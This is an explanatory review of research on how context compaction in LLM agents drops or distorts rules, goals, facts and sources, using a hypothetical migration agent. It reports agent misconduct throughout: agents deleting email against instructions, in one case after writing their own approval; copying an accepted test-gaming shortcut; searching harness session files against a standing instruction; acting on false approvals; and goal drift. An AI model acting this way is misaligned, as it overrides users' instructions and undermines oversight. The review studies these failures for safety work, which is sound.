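Suppose the migration agent finds the duplicate customer records just after a boundary. There are at least four ways for a lost or surviving rule to play out:

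| Outcome | What the summary contains | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing about asking | Deletes the duplicates |
| Weakened | "Take care when deleting customer records." | Makes a backup, then deletes them |
| Present but ignored | "Ask the user before deleting customer records." | Deletes them as part of a clean-up script |
| Absent but respected | Nothing about asking | Asks the user anyway, or finds that it lacks permission to delete |

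None of these experiments counts weakened rules separately. The judging models classified each rule as present or absent, so "take care when deleting" would have been counted as one or the other. Wang and colleagues told their judge to reject a rule if its wording had become too weak for an agent to recover the original. Salle and colleagues accepted a rule if the summary clearly implied it, and their two judges disagreed on 30 of the 269 constraints. A weakened rule may be more dangerous than a missing one, because an agent that makes a backup before deleting has followed the weakened rule, and a person skimming the summary would see that it mentions deletion and might not notice the change.

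Agents also ignore rules that are still in their context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction right after compaction in the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it wrote its own approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and went on to delete eight emails.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a Mistral model's compliance with one prohibition fell from 73% at turn 5 of a conversation to 20% at turn 25 without any compaction, while its compliance with positive requirements stayed above 90%. The title is a little too general, since compliance with three of the other four prohibitions stayed at 87% or higher.

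Wang and colleagues measured both problems together, using six rules and letting gpt-oss-120b respond freely. The model complied 73% of the time when the rule was at the start of a full 100,000-token history, and 32% of the time when it worked from a summary. With no rule, its responses complied 28% of the time. Placing the rule immediately after the summary raised compliance to 99.7%. Compaction caused most of the loss, but the model already failed to comply in about a quarter of cases with the full history.

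Losing a rule can also be harmless if the model learned the same behaviour in training. In Chen's scenarios, compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms by only 6. No model disclosed a customer's social security number after losing the rule against it. Training probably offers less protection against deleting duplicates, since that is routine in a migration. The workspace may offer more protection, for example if the database account doesn't allow deletions or a comment in the import script requires approval first. In a separate part of the study by Ying and colleagues, agents without the constraints did no harm when the environment made the forbidden action impossible.

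Checking the summary text is not enough to tell whether an agent will follow a standing instruction. In the inbox experiment, this check would have flagged the 75 sessions whose summaries lacked the instruction, but in 47 of them the agent deleted nothing. It would have passed the other 25, and in two of those the agent deleted email. When the instruction is missing, a session where the agent still respects it can have exactly the same summary as one where it doesn't. The outcome depends on the model's training, its permissions and whether it comes across any duplicates.

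Watching the agent stop to ask about the duplicates doesn't show that it is following the rule in its summary either, because it might have asked anyway. A tester can check by continuing from the same post-compaction state several times with the rule in the summary and several times without it, making sure the agent finds the duplicates each time. If it asks only when the rule is there, the rule is causing it to ask. If it asks either way, its training or the workspace is enough in this situation. If it deletes the records either way, a better summary won't fix the problem.

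## How summaries alter goals, facts and sources

A summary can mislead an agent with what it contains as well as with what it leaves out. Take the 212 rows missing from the migration's new contacts table. The agent's history describes the situation accurately, but the summariser has to condense it, and a small change in wording can change the meaning:

| Error | In the history | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
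| A subgoal replaces the goal | "I'll compare row counts to check that we haven't lost any customers." | "Goal: make the row counts match." |
| A guess becomes a fact | "The 212 missing rows may be duplicates." | "The 212 missing rows are duplicates." |
| Unfinished work becomes finished | "Contacts copied, but the row check still fails." | "Contacts copied and checked." |
| A statement loses its source | A comment in an old script: "Duplicates can be removed." | "Decision: duplicates can be removed." |

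An agent that reads the new goal, the false fact and the supposed decision has good reason to delete 212 rows from the old table, because that would make the counts match. If the import had failed on those rows, the agent would be deleting real customers' records. The deletion rule might still be in the summary, but the line about duplicates looks like the user's permission to delete.

### Failures that follow a line in the summary

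Min and Chen (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as messaging and notes, and compacted the history with OpenClaw's summary prompt. The agent failed 44 runs. Nine of these involved a faulty task, and the researchers traced the other 35 to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of those 35, the agent was following a specific line of the summary. Tool outputs supported four of those lines, contradicted three, and contained no support for the other 22.

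In 15 runs, the summary's next-step line reworded the task. In one, the user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary gave the next step as sending the film list, and the agent sent every title in the user's notes, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. The original instruction was still in the agent's context, because the harness never compacts it in this set-up, but the agent followed the reworded version.

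Tracing failures backwards has a weakness, because agents also follow the summary when they succeed. Min and Chen found that unsupported lines were correct nearly as often as supported ones (90.6% against 92.2%), but deleting the unsupported lines still helped. On a separate set of AppWorld tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 78.6% of tasks in all three runs with its full history and 64.3% with ordinary compaction. When an automatic judge removed unsupported lines from each summary, the figure rose to 73.2%. This is probably because losing a correct plan does little harm, since the agent can work it out again from the instruction, while a wrong plan can ruin the task.

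In one case, a user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as a decision to leave meditation out, and in two of three runs the agent deleted the meditation line instead of changing its answer to "no". Without that decision in the summary, all three runs succeeded.

These contexts held only about 10,000 tokens at their largest, so the size of the effect could be quite different at 160,000.

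### Subgoals and goal drift

Compaction seems to replace the whole goal less often than it rewords part of it. In the long coding jobs that Salle and colleagues studied, the goal and the agent's progress survived compaction because the agent could re-read its files. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports "goal drift" after compaction, but it measured lost project constraints, such as a retry limit, not a change of goal.

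Goal drift usually means an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. Two experiments have measured it in detail. Neither tested compaction, but both show how an agent's own history can cause drift.

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as managers of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and stocks that served one goal worked against the other. In one setting, the agent received emails and news articles that pressed it towards the other goal. In another, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions, which resembles a subgoal replacing a goal.

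The main drift score is the share of the budget that the agent spent on the right stocks when nothing pulled it away from its goal, minus the share it spent on them in the test. If those shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. A second score measures the stocks that the agent kept but should have sold after the temporary goal ended.

With a plain system prompt and a profit goal, the emails and articles led to main drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93. A stronger prompt, which told the agent to ignore everything except its goal, nearly eliminated the drift, but it was less effective after the agent had been given a temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens.

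To find out why, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length. Drift fell sharply for almost every model, so context length was probably not the main cause. When they replaced only the agent's own responses with meaningless text, drift rose with the number of such responses. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

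Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On their own, these models kept to the profit goal almost perfectly through 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then gave them a prefilled history from a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, placing the text in each model's context as if that model had written it earlier. They measured drift roughly as the share of the budget in the wrong stocks. Over the next ten quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. The effect was weaker in a simpler simulation about ordering patients in an emergency room, where most models recovered.

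After pursuing a temporary goal for a long time, many models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old holdings. Those holdings were part of the workspace, so a summary could not have removed them.

Compaction could reduce this kind of drift or make it worse. It removes the earlier turns that an agent would otherwise copy, but the summary could turn the pattern in those turns into an explicit goal, such as "make the row counts match". Neither study shows which effect is larger.

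### How guesses become facts

Language models tend to broaden conclusions when they summarise, at least in science. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the source abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped a quantity (so that "75% of patients" became "patients"), used the present tense, or recommended an action. The odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries as in the original abstracts. When the models summarised full medical articles, the odds were nearly five times as high as in expert-written summaries.

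Asking for accuracy did not stop ChatGPT-4o from broadening conclusions. Broad conclusions appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts, in 65 of the model's summaries, and in 80 when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. Summaries by the Claude models in the study did not differ significantly from the originals. These rates shouldn't be applied to current agents, because a change of tense is often harmless and the newest models tested date from early 2025. But the same kind of change in an agent's summary would turn "the import failed on date fields in the orders table" into "the import fails on date fields", and the agent might then rewrite code that works for the other tables.

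*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found a similar change in memory products, which extract facts from conversations and store them for later use. As in compaction, a model rewrites a history that a later step will rely on. Kwon gave two of these products, mem0 and LangMem, conversations in which someone mentioned early on that a colleague called Alice was an administrator, although she now had only a viewer's permissions. When the conversation included the correction, both products updated their record, and an agent using it granted none of 16 requests that exceeded her permissions. When the change had happened outside the conversation, both products stored her administrator role as a plain fact, with nothing to mark it as old. The agent then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

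Kwon also put different wordings of the false claim directly into the prompt. When the wording was "Alice's clearance is admin", all five models granted 81% of requests. When it was that Alice was "probably" an admin, they granted between 0% and 40%. These tests were small and artificial, but they suggest it matters whether the summariser keeps the words "may be" in the note about the 212 missing rows.

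The agent may also have trouble correcting the error later. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reads several files, decides that a function is causing a test to fail, and writes a fix. Its summary records that it has identified the root cause. If the test fails again, the agent needs the observations that led to that conclusion and the other explanations it rejected, but compaction may have removed both. The migration agent can at least recheck the 212 rows if it has reason to doubt that they are duplicates.

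Comparing several summaries with the source can expose overconfident ones. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), which deals with financial texts, describes an agent that does this and picks the summary that overclaims least. In preliminary experiments, letting the agent also edit the summaries tended to make decisions less faithful to the source.

### Unfinished work recorded as done

A false record of completion is dangerous because it leaves the agent no reason to return to the task. If the summary lists the contacts table as copied and checked when some rows are missing, the agent moves on to the next table and nobody looks for those rows.

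*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested false records by editing histories directly, without compaction. The researchers froze 319 runs in which an agent had stored a wrong value, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan. They then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from different versions of the history, and measured what share of the next two or three values ended up correct. With the original history, 50% were correct. This fell to 44% when the researchers edited the history to show that the agent had stored the correct value, although the stored value was still wrong. When they kept the mistake in the history and added a truthful note giving the correct value, 66% were correct, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

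So the agent did better when it could see the mistake and the correction than when the history showed no mistake. It had the correct value in both cases, but only the note showed that work remained.

In a second experiment, on AppWorld, the researchers varied both the record of a database write and whether the write had taken effect. When the write had not taken effect, a record that it had succeeded lowered the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When the write had taken effect, the same record raised the share from 38% to 49%. An agent can therefore go wrong by skipping work it still has to do or by repeating work it has finished.

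Real compactions seem to cause the second problem too. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the last decision in AppWorld tasks, where the agent should recognise that it has finished and stop. The agent stopped in 66.6% of samples with the full history and 44.6% with a summary under a very tight limit of 2,000 tokens. They also restored 590 compaction boundaries and let the agent continue from each one with either the summary or the intact recent history. With the summary, the app was about 11 percentage points more likely to reject the agent's first action, and the agent repeated more of its earlier calls over the next few actions.

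Reading a file twice wastes a little time, but if the migration agent copies a table twice, it could create thousands of duplicate customer records and then have to decide whether to delete them.

An agent's history can contain a false claim of completion before it is summarised. In the runs from which Pakhomov and colleagues took their frozen states, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished. In 393 of these, a stored value was wrong even though the agent's own record included confirmation that it had set the value. A faithful summary of such a history would also describe the work as done, so a tester who finds a false claim in a summary needs to check whether it was already in the history.

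### Statements without a source

A harness labels each message as coming from the user, the model or a tool. A summary merges these messages into one text, so the sources are lost unless the summariser records them. In the migration, the comment about duplicates might be years old and refer to a different database. Once the summary lists it under "Decisions", the agent can't tell it apart from something the user said yesterday.

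Min and Chen found that tool outputs and earlier summaries supported only 13.9% of the entries that OpenClaw's summaries listed as pending requests from the user. This figure overstates the problem, because the researchers did not count the user's original instruction as a source, and many of these entries may have restated it. But 21 of the 29 summary prompts they collected from agent systems call for decisions or next steps. A summariser following such a prompt has to write some plans of its own, which then appear alongside what the user or a tool established.

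*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents lose track of where a statement came from, although it studies memories kept between tasks rather than compaction. The researchers built 350 pairs of histories. In one history of each pair, the user stated a fact or decision. In the other, the same statement came from a source that gave the agent no authority to act on it, such as a tool output or an assistant suggestion that the user had never accepted. The researchers tested seven methods of writing memories with each of seven models, and 48 of the 49 combinations sometimes stored statements from these unauthorized sources as if they had more authority than their source allowed. On average, the models kept such statements in 26% of cases and overstated the authority of about two-thirds of those they kept.

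Better instructions helped more with this problem than with lost rules. When the prompt specified which statement to keep, the models overstated its authority in 56% of cases. Adding instructions to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had agreed reduced this to 10%, and the models kept the statement about as often as before.

The agent also has to understand what a source implies about a statement. In Kwon's test, adding the words "a user states" to the false claim about Alice made almost no difference for four of the five models. Zhan and colleagues instead attached labels that specified what each statement could authorise. In a complete run from history to action, automatic labels reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero without reducing the agent's success at legitimate tasks. For the migration, "from a comment in an old script, not approved by the user" would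 probably be better than just "from a comment in an old script".

### When the summary records an accepted shortcut

A summary can be accurate and still encourage bad behaviour. Suppose the orders table also failed its row check, and the agent got past the check by adding blank rows. The summary might include the line "Orders: added placeholder rows, row check passed." After reading it, the agent could use the same method for the 212 missing contacts.

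*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how agents respond to a shortcut that an automatic check has accepted. The agents solved programming problems in which one faulty test rejected every correct solution. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

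Vaid's experiments did not include compaction, so we can only infer from related results whether a summary that records an accepted shortcut has the same effect.

Some results suggest that a summary could lead an agent to cheat. When the record showed a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. Among agents that saw no example of cheating, 30 of 68 cheated after reading one sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 cheated when the record was empty and the sentence was absent. A summary could easily include such a sentence because it is true and useful.

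In another experiment, by contrast, most of the effect of seeing an accepted cheat disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% if it hadn't. Notes are a lot like a summary, but the fresh agent had a different problem to solve, whereas an agent usually continues the same job after compaction and may meet the same faulty check again.

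The effect probably depends on how much of the shortcut the summary keeps. "Row check passed" gives the agent little to copy, while "added placeholder rows, row check passed" gives it the method and the apparent approval. A later correction may only partly help. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

### When losing history helps

If agents copy bad patterns from their history, a summary that leaves those patterns out should improve their behaviour, and there is some evidence for this. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested models in conversations where a user had pressed them to accept a false claim. Telling the model to start afresh, or having the user withdraw the claim, restored normal answers in only 2 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. Removing, shortening or summarising the misleading part of the conversation worked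 much more reliably.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes. Showing a model only its most recent turns let it work accurately for longer. But each step of the task depended only on the current state, so the model lost nothing it needed. In a database migration, by contrast, a decision about customer IDs in the first hour affects every later table.

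Summaries can help in ways other than removing errors. In *ERA* (2025), agents in simulated household and robot-arm tasks wrote summaries of their own progress, which raised success rates by 8 to 10%. One step of history with a summary worked better than three to five steps of history. *When History Is Multimodal* (2026) describes the trade-off in an extreme case, where the agent keeps only the last few turns. This can help when old material keeps the agent from trying a new approach, but the agent also loses any earlier evidence it would have needed to combine with later results.

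The effect of removing a mistake from an agent's history depends on whether the mistake changed anything outside the context. A false claim in a conversation has no effect once it is gone from the context, but a wrong value in a database remains after every mention of it is gone. This explains why the agents tested by Pakhomov and colleagues did worse with a cleaned-up history, a result that may seem to conflict with the findings above.

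Suppose the migration agent imported 300 orders with the wrong dates before it fixed the import script. The summary can leave out the failed attempts to fix the script, and the agent may well work better without them. But it has to record that 300 orders in the new database still have the wrong dates, or the agent will have no reason to correct them.

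## How errors build up over many summaries

Suppose the migration agent's twentieth summary leaves out the 300 orders with wrong dates. The model writes the next summary from the twentieth one and the 70 or so steps since, so every later summary will also lack the orders unless the agent comes across them again in the workspace or someone mentions them.

Most coding agents build each summary on the previous one, even though they often keep the full transcript in storage. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) lists Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode, Goose and Cursor among them. They do this because summarizing the full transcript each time is slow and expensive. In the paper's example, writing a fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history takes about 26 minutes and costs $13 at Claude Fable 5's prices. The example assumes a new summary for every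 query, and writing one only at each boundary would be much cheaper. But by the migration's last boundary, the transcript is 4.92 million tokens long, so even a model with a 1-million-token window couldn't read it in one call.

*ConCise* (2026) uses information theory to describe the consequence. If each summary depends only on the previous one and on new material that doesn't repeat the old facts, later summaries can't contain more information about an early fact than earlier ones did. The paper concludes that early facts become less accurate as the chain gets longer. This is slightly too strong, since a model can copy a fact perfectly, so how fast facts disappear has to be measured.

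### The simplest model

Let r be the retention rate, the probability that an item in the context survives one compaction with its meaning intact. Assume that r is the same at every boundary, that what happens at one boundary doesn't affect the next, and that lost items never return. The probability that an item survives k boundaries is then

r × r × … × r = r^k

At a retention rate of r = 0.95, the deletion rule has a 60% chance of surviving 10 boundaries, a 36% chance of surviving 20 and a 17% chance of surviving all 35. For a 90% chance of surviving all 35, r would have to be 0.997.

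*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* applies the same formula to the steps of a long task and points out that small improvements help a great deal once r is high. The chance of survival falls to a half after about 14 boundaries at r = 0.95, but after about 69 at r = 0.99. A job with many rules needs an even higher rate. If a user gives ten rules and each has a retention rate of 99%, the chance that all ten survive 20 boundaries is 13%.

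### When lost items come back

Items do sometimes return. The user may repeat a rule, the harness may read it again from a file, or the agent may restate it while working, as Wang and colleagues observed. Let q be the probability that an item missing after one boundary is back after the next. If p is the probability that the item is present now, then after one more boundary it is

r × p + q × (1 − p)

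The first part covers items that were present and survived, and the second covers items that were missing and came back. After many boundaries the probability stops changing. Setting the expression equal to p and solving gives the long-run presence:

p = q ÷ (q + 1 − r)

With r = 0.95 and q = 0.20, this is 0.20 ÷ 0.25, or 80%. With q = 0.01 it is only 17%.

A long-run presence of 80% still leaves long gaps. On average, the rule stays for 20 boundaries and then goes missing for five, or about 350 steps in the migration. Recovery doesn't prevent the first loss, so the chance that the rule never goes missing during the first 20 boundaries is still 36%. If the agent finds and deletes the duplicate customer records during a gap, the rule's later return won't restore them.

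The recovery rate, q, depends heavily on where the information is. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an agent resume software tasks with neither its history nor a summary. The agent solved 71.9% of the tasks when it started from the repository as it stood three-quarters of the way through. It solved 15.6% when it started from the original repository, presumably because it had too few actions left to redo the work. Progress saved in files therefore has a high q, while a rule that the user typed once may have a q close to zero.

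This difference also shows up in whole runs. When Salle and colleagues lowered the compaction threshold from 380,000 to 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 went from about two compactions per run to 15, and its scores on long coding and research jobs didn't measurably change. The anti-cheating rules, which existed only in the context, kept disappearing. (The older GPT-5.3-Codex did suffer. Its score for reproducing research papers was about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more, and 0.38 at 160,000.)

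*Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) has the longest chain of real compactions among these studies. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited source files while the harness compacted its context 108 times. At the start, the agent read ten invented facts, such as a code for a build freeze, from a file that Saha deleted straight afterwards. The first summary left out all ten, and 106 of the 108 summaries lacked them. By the end, the agent was searching the harness's own session files to reconstruct the facts, against a standing instruction. In a second run, the harness put the facts back after each of 138 compactions. They reached the agent every time, although the final summary contained none of them, so the quality of the summaries hardly affected whether the facts stayed available in that run.

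### Why one boundary can't settle the long-run rate

Most tests of compaction measure retention at a single boundary. Even if the simple model were exactly right, such a test would be a poor way to predict retention over long runs. If 95 of 100 rules survive, the true retention rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Over 20 boundaries, the lower rate would leave 10% of the rules and the higher rate 67%.

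A larger sample would narrow that range, but it wouldn't show whether the boundaries are independent. Imagine that half of all items never fail, perhaps because the agent uses them constantly, and the other half have a retention rate of 90%. Retention at the first boundary is still 95%. After 20 boundaries, however, the share that survives is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.90^20 ≈ 0.56

which is 56% instead of 36%. The fragile items disappear early, so the ones that remain are increasingly the safe ones. By the twenty-first boundary, retention among the survivors has risen to almost 99%.

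Retention can also fall with time. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows one fact, a person's favourite skincare brand, through a summary that a model rewrote after every session. In session 8 the fact was at word 136 of 340. By session 30 the summary had grown and the fact had moved towards the end, to word 1,164 of 1,255. Over the next five sessions the rewrites exceeded their word limit, and the fact was lost when the system cut them from the end. A test after any of the early rewrites would have found the fact still in the summary.

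The results of two studies that measured several boundaries differ from the simple model in opposite directions. *Facts as First Class Objects* placed 20 project constraints in a conversation of 88 turns and summarised it three times, with more work added between summaries. Salle and colleagues counted how many of ProgramBench's three rules were missing from each summary in a run. The last column shows the result expected if the rate at the first boundary had stayed constant.

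| Study | Kept at the first boundary | Kept later | Constant-rate prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Facts as First Class Objects* | 91% | 46% after the third | 75% |
| Salle and colleagues | 69% | 36% at the tenth | 3% |

In *Facts as First Class Objects*, total compression rose over successive rounds from 9-fold to 17-fold and then 31-fold, leaving less space for each constraint. A harness that limits the length of its summaries while the work keeps growing would have a similar effect.

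In the ProgramBench runs, more rules were lost at the first boundary than at any later one. From the first boundary to the tenth, retention works out to about 93% per boundary. A plausible reason for the larger first loss is that the first summariser has to pick the rules out of at least 160,000 tokens of history, while later ones can copy any surviving rule from a short summary. The 93% average also combines models that differ greatly, as in the example with safe and fragile items. Late boundaries come mostly from the GPT models, which compacted more often and lost more rules than Claude Opus 4.6, so retention for a single model after the first boundary may be higher than 93%.

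So an average loss of one rule in three at a first boundary doesn't mean that a third of the remaining rules will disappear each time. A good first result also doesn't guarantee that little will be lost over many summaries. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports that most models, rewriting their working memory after every step, kept 92% to 100% of the values they had computed. If those rates held for each of 20 rewrites, between 19% and 100% of the values would be left at the end.

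### What repeated rewriting does to a text

Rewriting can change a text a lot even when nothing has to be shortened. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small language models translated English passages of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. One passage was about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell from the lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, it was about a bus fined $50,000 because a rock fell off it. After 100 rounds, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock. The number stayed the same while its meaning changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payout, so a check that only searched the text for "50,000" would have missed the errors.

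Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored factual accuracy by checking each version against the original. In chains that mixed several languages and models, accuracy fell to between 5% and 8% by the tenth round and to 4% by the hundredth. Chains that used French lost much less accuracy than those that used Thai. Telling the model not to add, omit or change any details reduced the loss, as did lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At the lowest temperature, accuracy slipped in the first two rounds and then stayed level, presumably because the model had settled on a wording it could reproduce.

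These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind current coding agents. Translation is also a different task from summarising, so we can infer little about compaction from the rates. But the experiment shows that a chain of rewrites can stop losing information, and that an early distortion can persist for 90 rounds.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated the effect of shortening an agent's history once from the effect of shortening it repeatedly. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, two of the four lamps on the screen show how the player must set two dials, but the player has to work this out. Every game's rules fit in 300 characters.

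An experiment tested six models on a game in two setups. In one, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one life each, and each agent left the next a note of at most 300 characters, based on its own life and the note it had received. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight lives, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four.

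When each new agent received the complete record, the loss disappeared, so changing agents did not cause it. Liu then kept the 300-character notes but let the writer of each note read the record of every earlier life. This recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest, though the benefit was clearer for stronger models. The share of a game's rules covered by one model's notes rose from 24% to 47%. Most of the loss therefore came from summarising summaries, and less from the length limit.

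The formula r^k doesn't describe this kind of loss, because the missing rules were never in the notes. Some rules become clear only after several lives, and no writer in the ordinary chain saw more than one. Telling writers to record their evidence, or to keep a ledger of confirmed and open questions, changed little. The migration agent could have the same problem. Comparing the import errors in three tables might make the cause of the 212 missing rows obvious. But by the time the agent reaches the third table, its summaries may have kept all its conclusions about the first two and dropped the error messages it now needs.

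### Context collapse

Sometimes a single rewrite deletes nearly everything. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that collected useful strategies while working through AppWorld tasks. A model rewrote the whole collection at each step. At step 60 the collection was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite reduced the collection to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without any collection.

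Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. They describe only one case, which doesn't show how often collapse happens. The text that collapsed was also a store of lessons for new tasks, and losing detail from it matters less than losing detail halfway through a database migration.

Average retention can hide collapse. Suppose each compaction has a 2% chance of losing everything and otherwise keeps everything. Each item's retention rate is then 98%, the same as if each item independently had a 2% chance of being lost. After 20 compactions, about a third of the runs have lost everything and the rest have lost nothing. With independent losses, almost every run would have lost some items, and the average loss would be about a third. The two cases also call for different safeguards. A check for empty summaries would miss a collapse that left a 122-token summary, but a harness could easily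 flag a summary that is 99% shorter than the last one.

Rules can also disappear together on a smaller scale, for example if a model drops a whole section of instructions. The ProgramBench data show only a slight sign of this. GPT-5.4 left out all three rules in 25% of its summaries, compared with the roughly 20% expected from its average if it lost each rule independently and equally often. Even that small difference might come from combining early summaries with late ones.

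### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested whether a model's past mistakes cause new ones. Models kept a running total of numbers that they looked up in a list, and the researchers replaced a chosen share of the earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect with a clean history but also got worse as the errors increased. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

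Current agents generally reason before they act, so they may be less likely to repeat a mistake just because it is in their history. But if a summary contains a false statement, an agent can reason correctly from it and still reach a wrong conclusion.

Chu (2026) measured how often false permissions enter summaries in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* Two small open-weight models worked on record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks, and Chu compared their summaries with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do. On new tasks, false approvals appeared in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's. In one case, a man had approved a change and then withdrawn his approval, but the summary still listed it. When Chu replaced false approvals with neutral filler and reran the agents from the same point, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 of 120 runs. A later set of runs showed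 a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48. Chu chose to pool the first set after seeing the results, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

A rate of 1.3% sounds low, but it applies at every boundary. Over the migration's 35 boundaries, the chance of at least one false approval would be

1 − 0.987^35 ≈ 0.37

or 37%. At 0.1% it would be 3%. Chu's tasks each included a tempting forbidden action, so ordinary work could well produce fewer false approvals.

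Chu followed each agent across only one boundary. In Saha's much longer runs, summaries passed on invented accounts of the task's progress. The migration agent could also make its own error look more credible. It reads that the user approved removing duplicates, deletes 40 records from the live database, and writes "removed 40 duplicates, as approved" in its next summary. The summary now has two statements that agree, and the conversation that would contradict both is gone.

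*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that this kind of feedback will make task errors grow faster than the number of compactions, while a memory that can retrieve the original records should keep errors roughly constant. The prediction is useful because independent loss produces a curve that flattens instead. At r = 0.95, the chance of having lost a given rule is 23% after five boundaries, 40% after ten and 64% after 20, so each further boundary adds less than the one before. A steepening curve would suggest that errors are causing more errors, but it wouldn't prove it, since a task that succeeds with two lost facts but fails with three could produce the same curve.

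### When errors stop growing

Repeated rewriting doesn't always do much harm. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) put the stored memories of nine long conversations through up to 20 rounds of consolidation, in which a system merges and rewrites its entries. Retention of rare facts fell by about 12% to 13% over 20 rounds, or less than 1% per round. The hallucination rate among newly written entries was high but didn't grow, going from 26.6% to 24.7%. The rounds ran one after another, apparently with no new work added between them, whereas an agent's summary has to cover new work as well as old facts.

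An agent can correct some errors by checking the workspace. If the summary wrongly lists the contacts table as complete, a final count of customers will probably expose the mistake. A false record of approval is harder to catch because counting rows won't reveal it. Checking also makes runs longer and more expensive. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs with one memory-rewriting system reached 100 or more calls, at eight times the cost, while no runs without the system reached 100.

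### Telling the patterns apart

To find out which of these patterns an agent follows, a tester needs to collect every summary from many long runs, not just the first and last of each run, and mark whether each rule and fact is present, changed or missing in each summary.

| Pattern | What the summaries show | What else would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decay | Items disappear a few at a time | Retention among the surviving items is about the same at every boundary |
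| Sudden collapse | Many items disappear together, often with a sharp fall in length | Losses fall on the same boundary more often than chance would predict |
| Self-reinforcing error | New errors become more common after the first one | Removing the first error and continuing from the same boundary reduces later errors |
| Self-correction | Missing items return, or false statements disappear | The history shows where the correct information came from |

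If each summary keeps a larger share of the surviving items than the one before, some items are probably safer than others. If the share falls, older items are probably becoming more fragile, as the skincare brand did. Either trend could also come from a change in which runs remain, since runs that reach the thirtieth summary tend to involve harder jobs and models that use more tokens. Following the same runs throughout is therefore safer than comparing all first summaries with all thirtieth ones.

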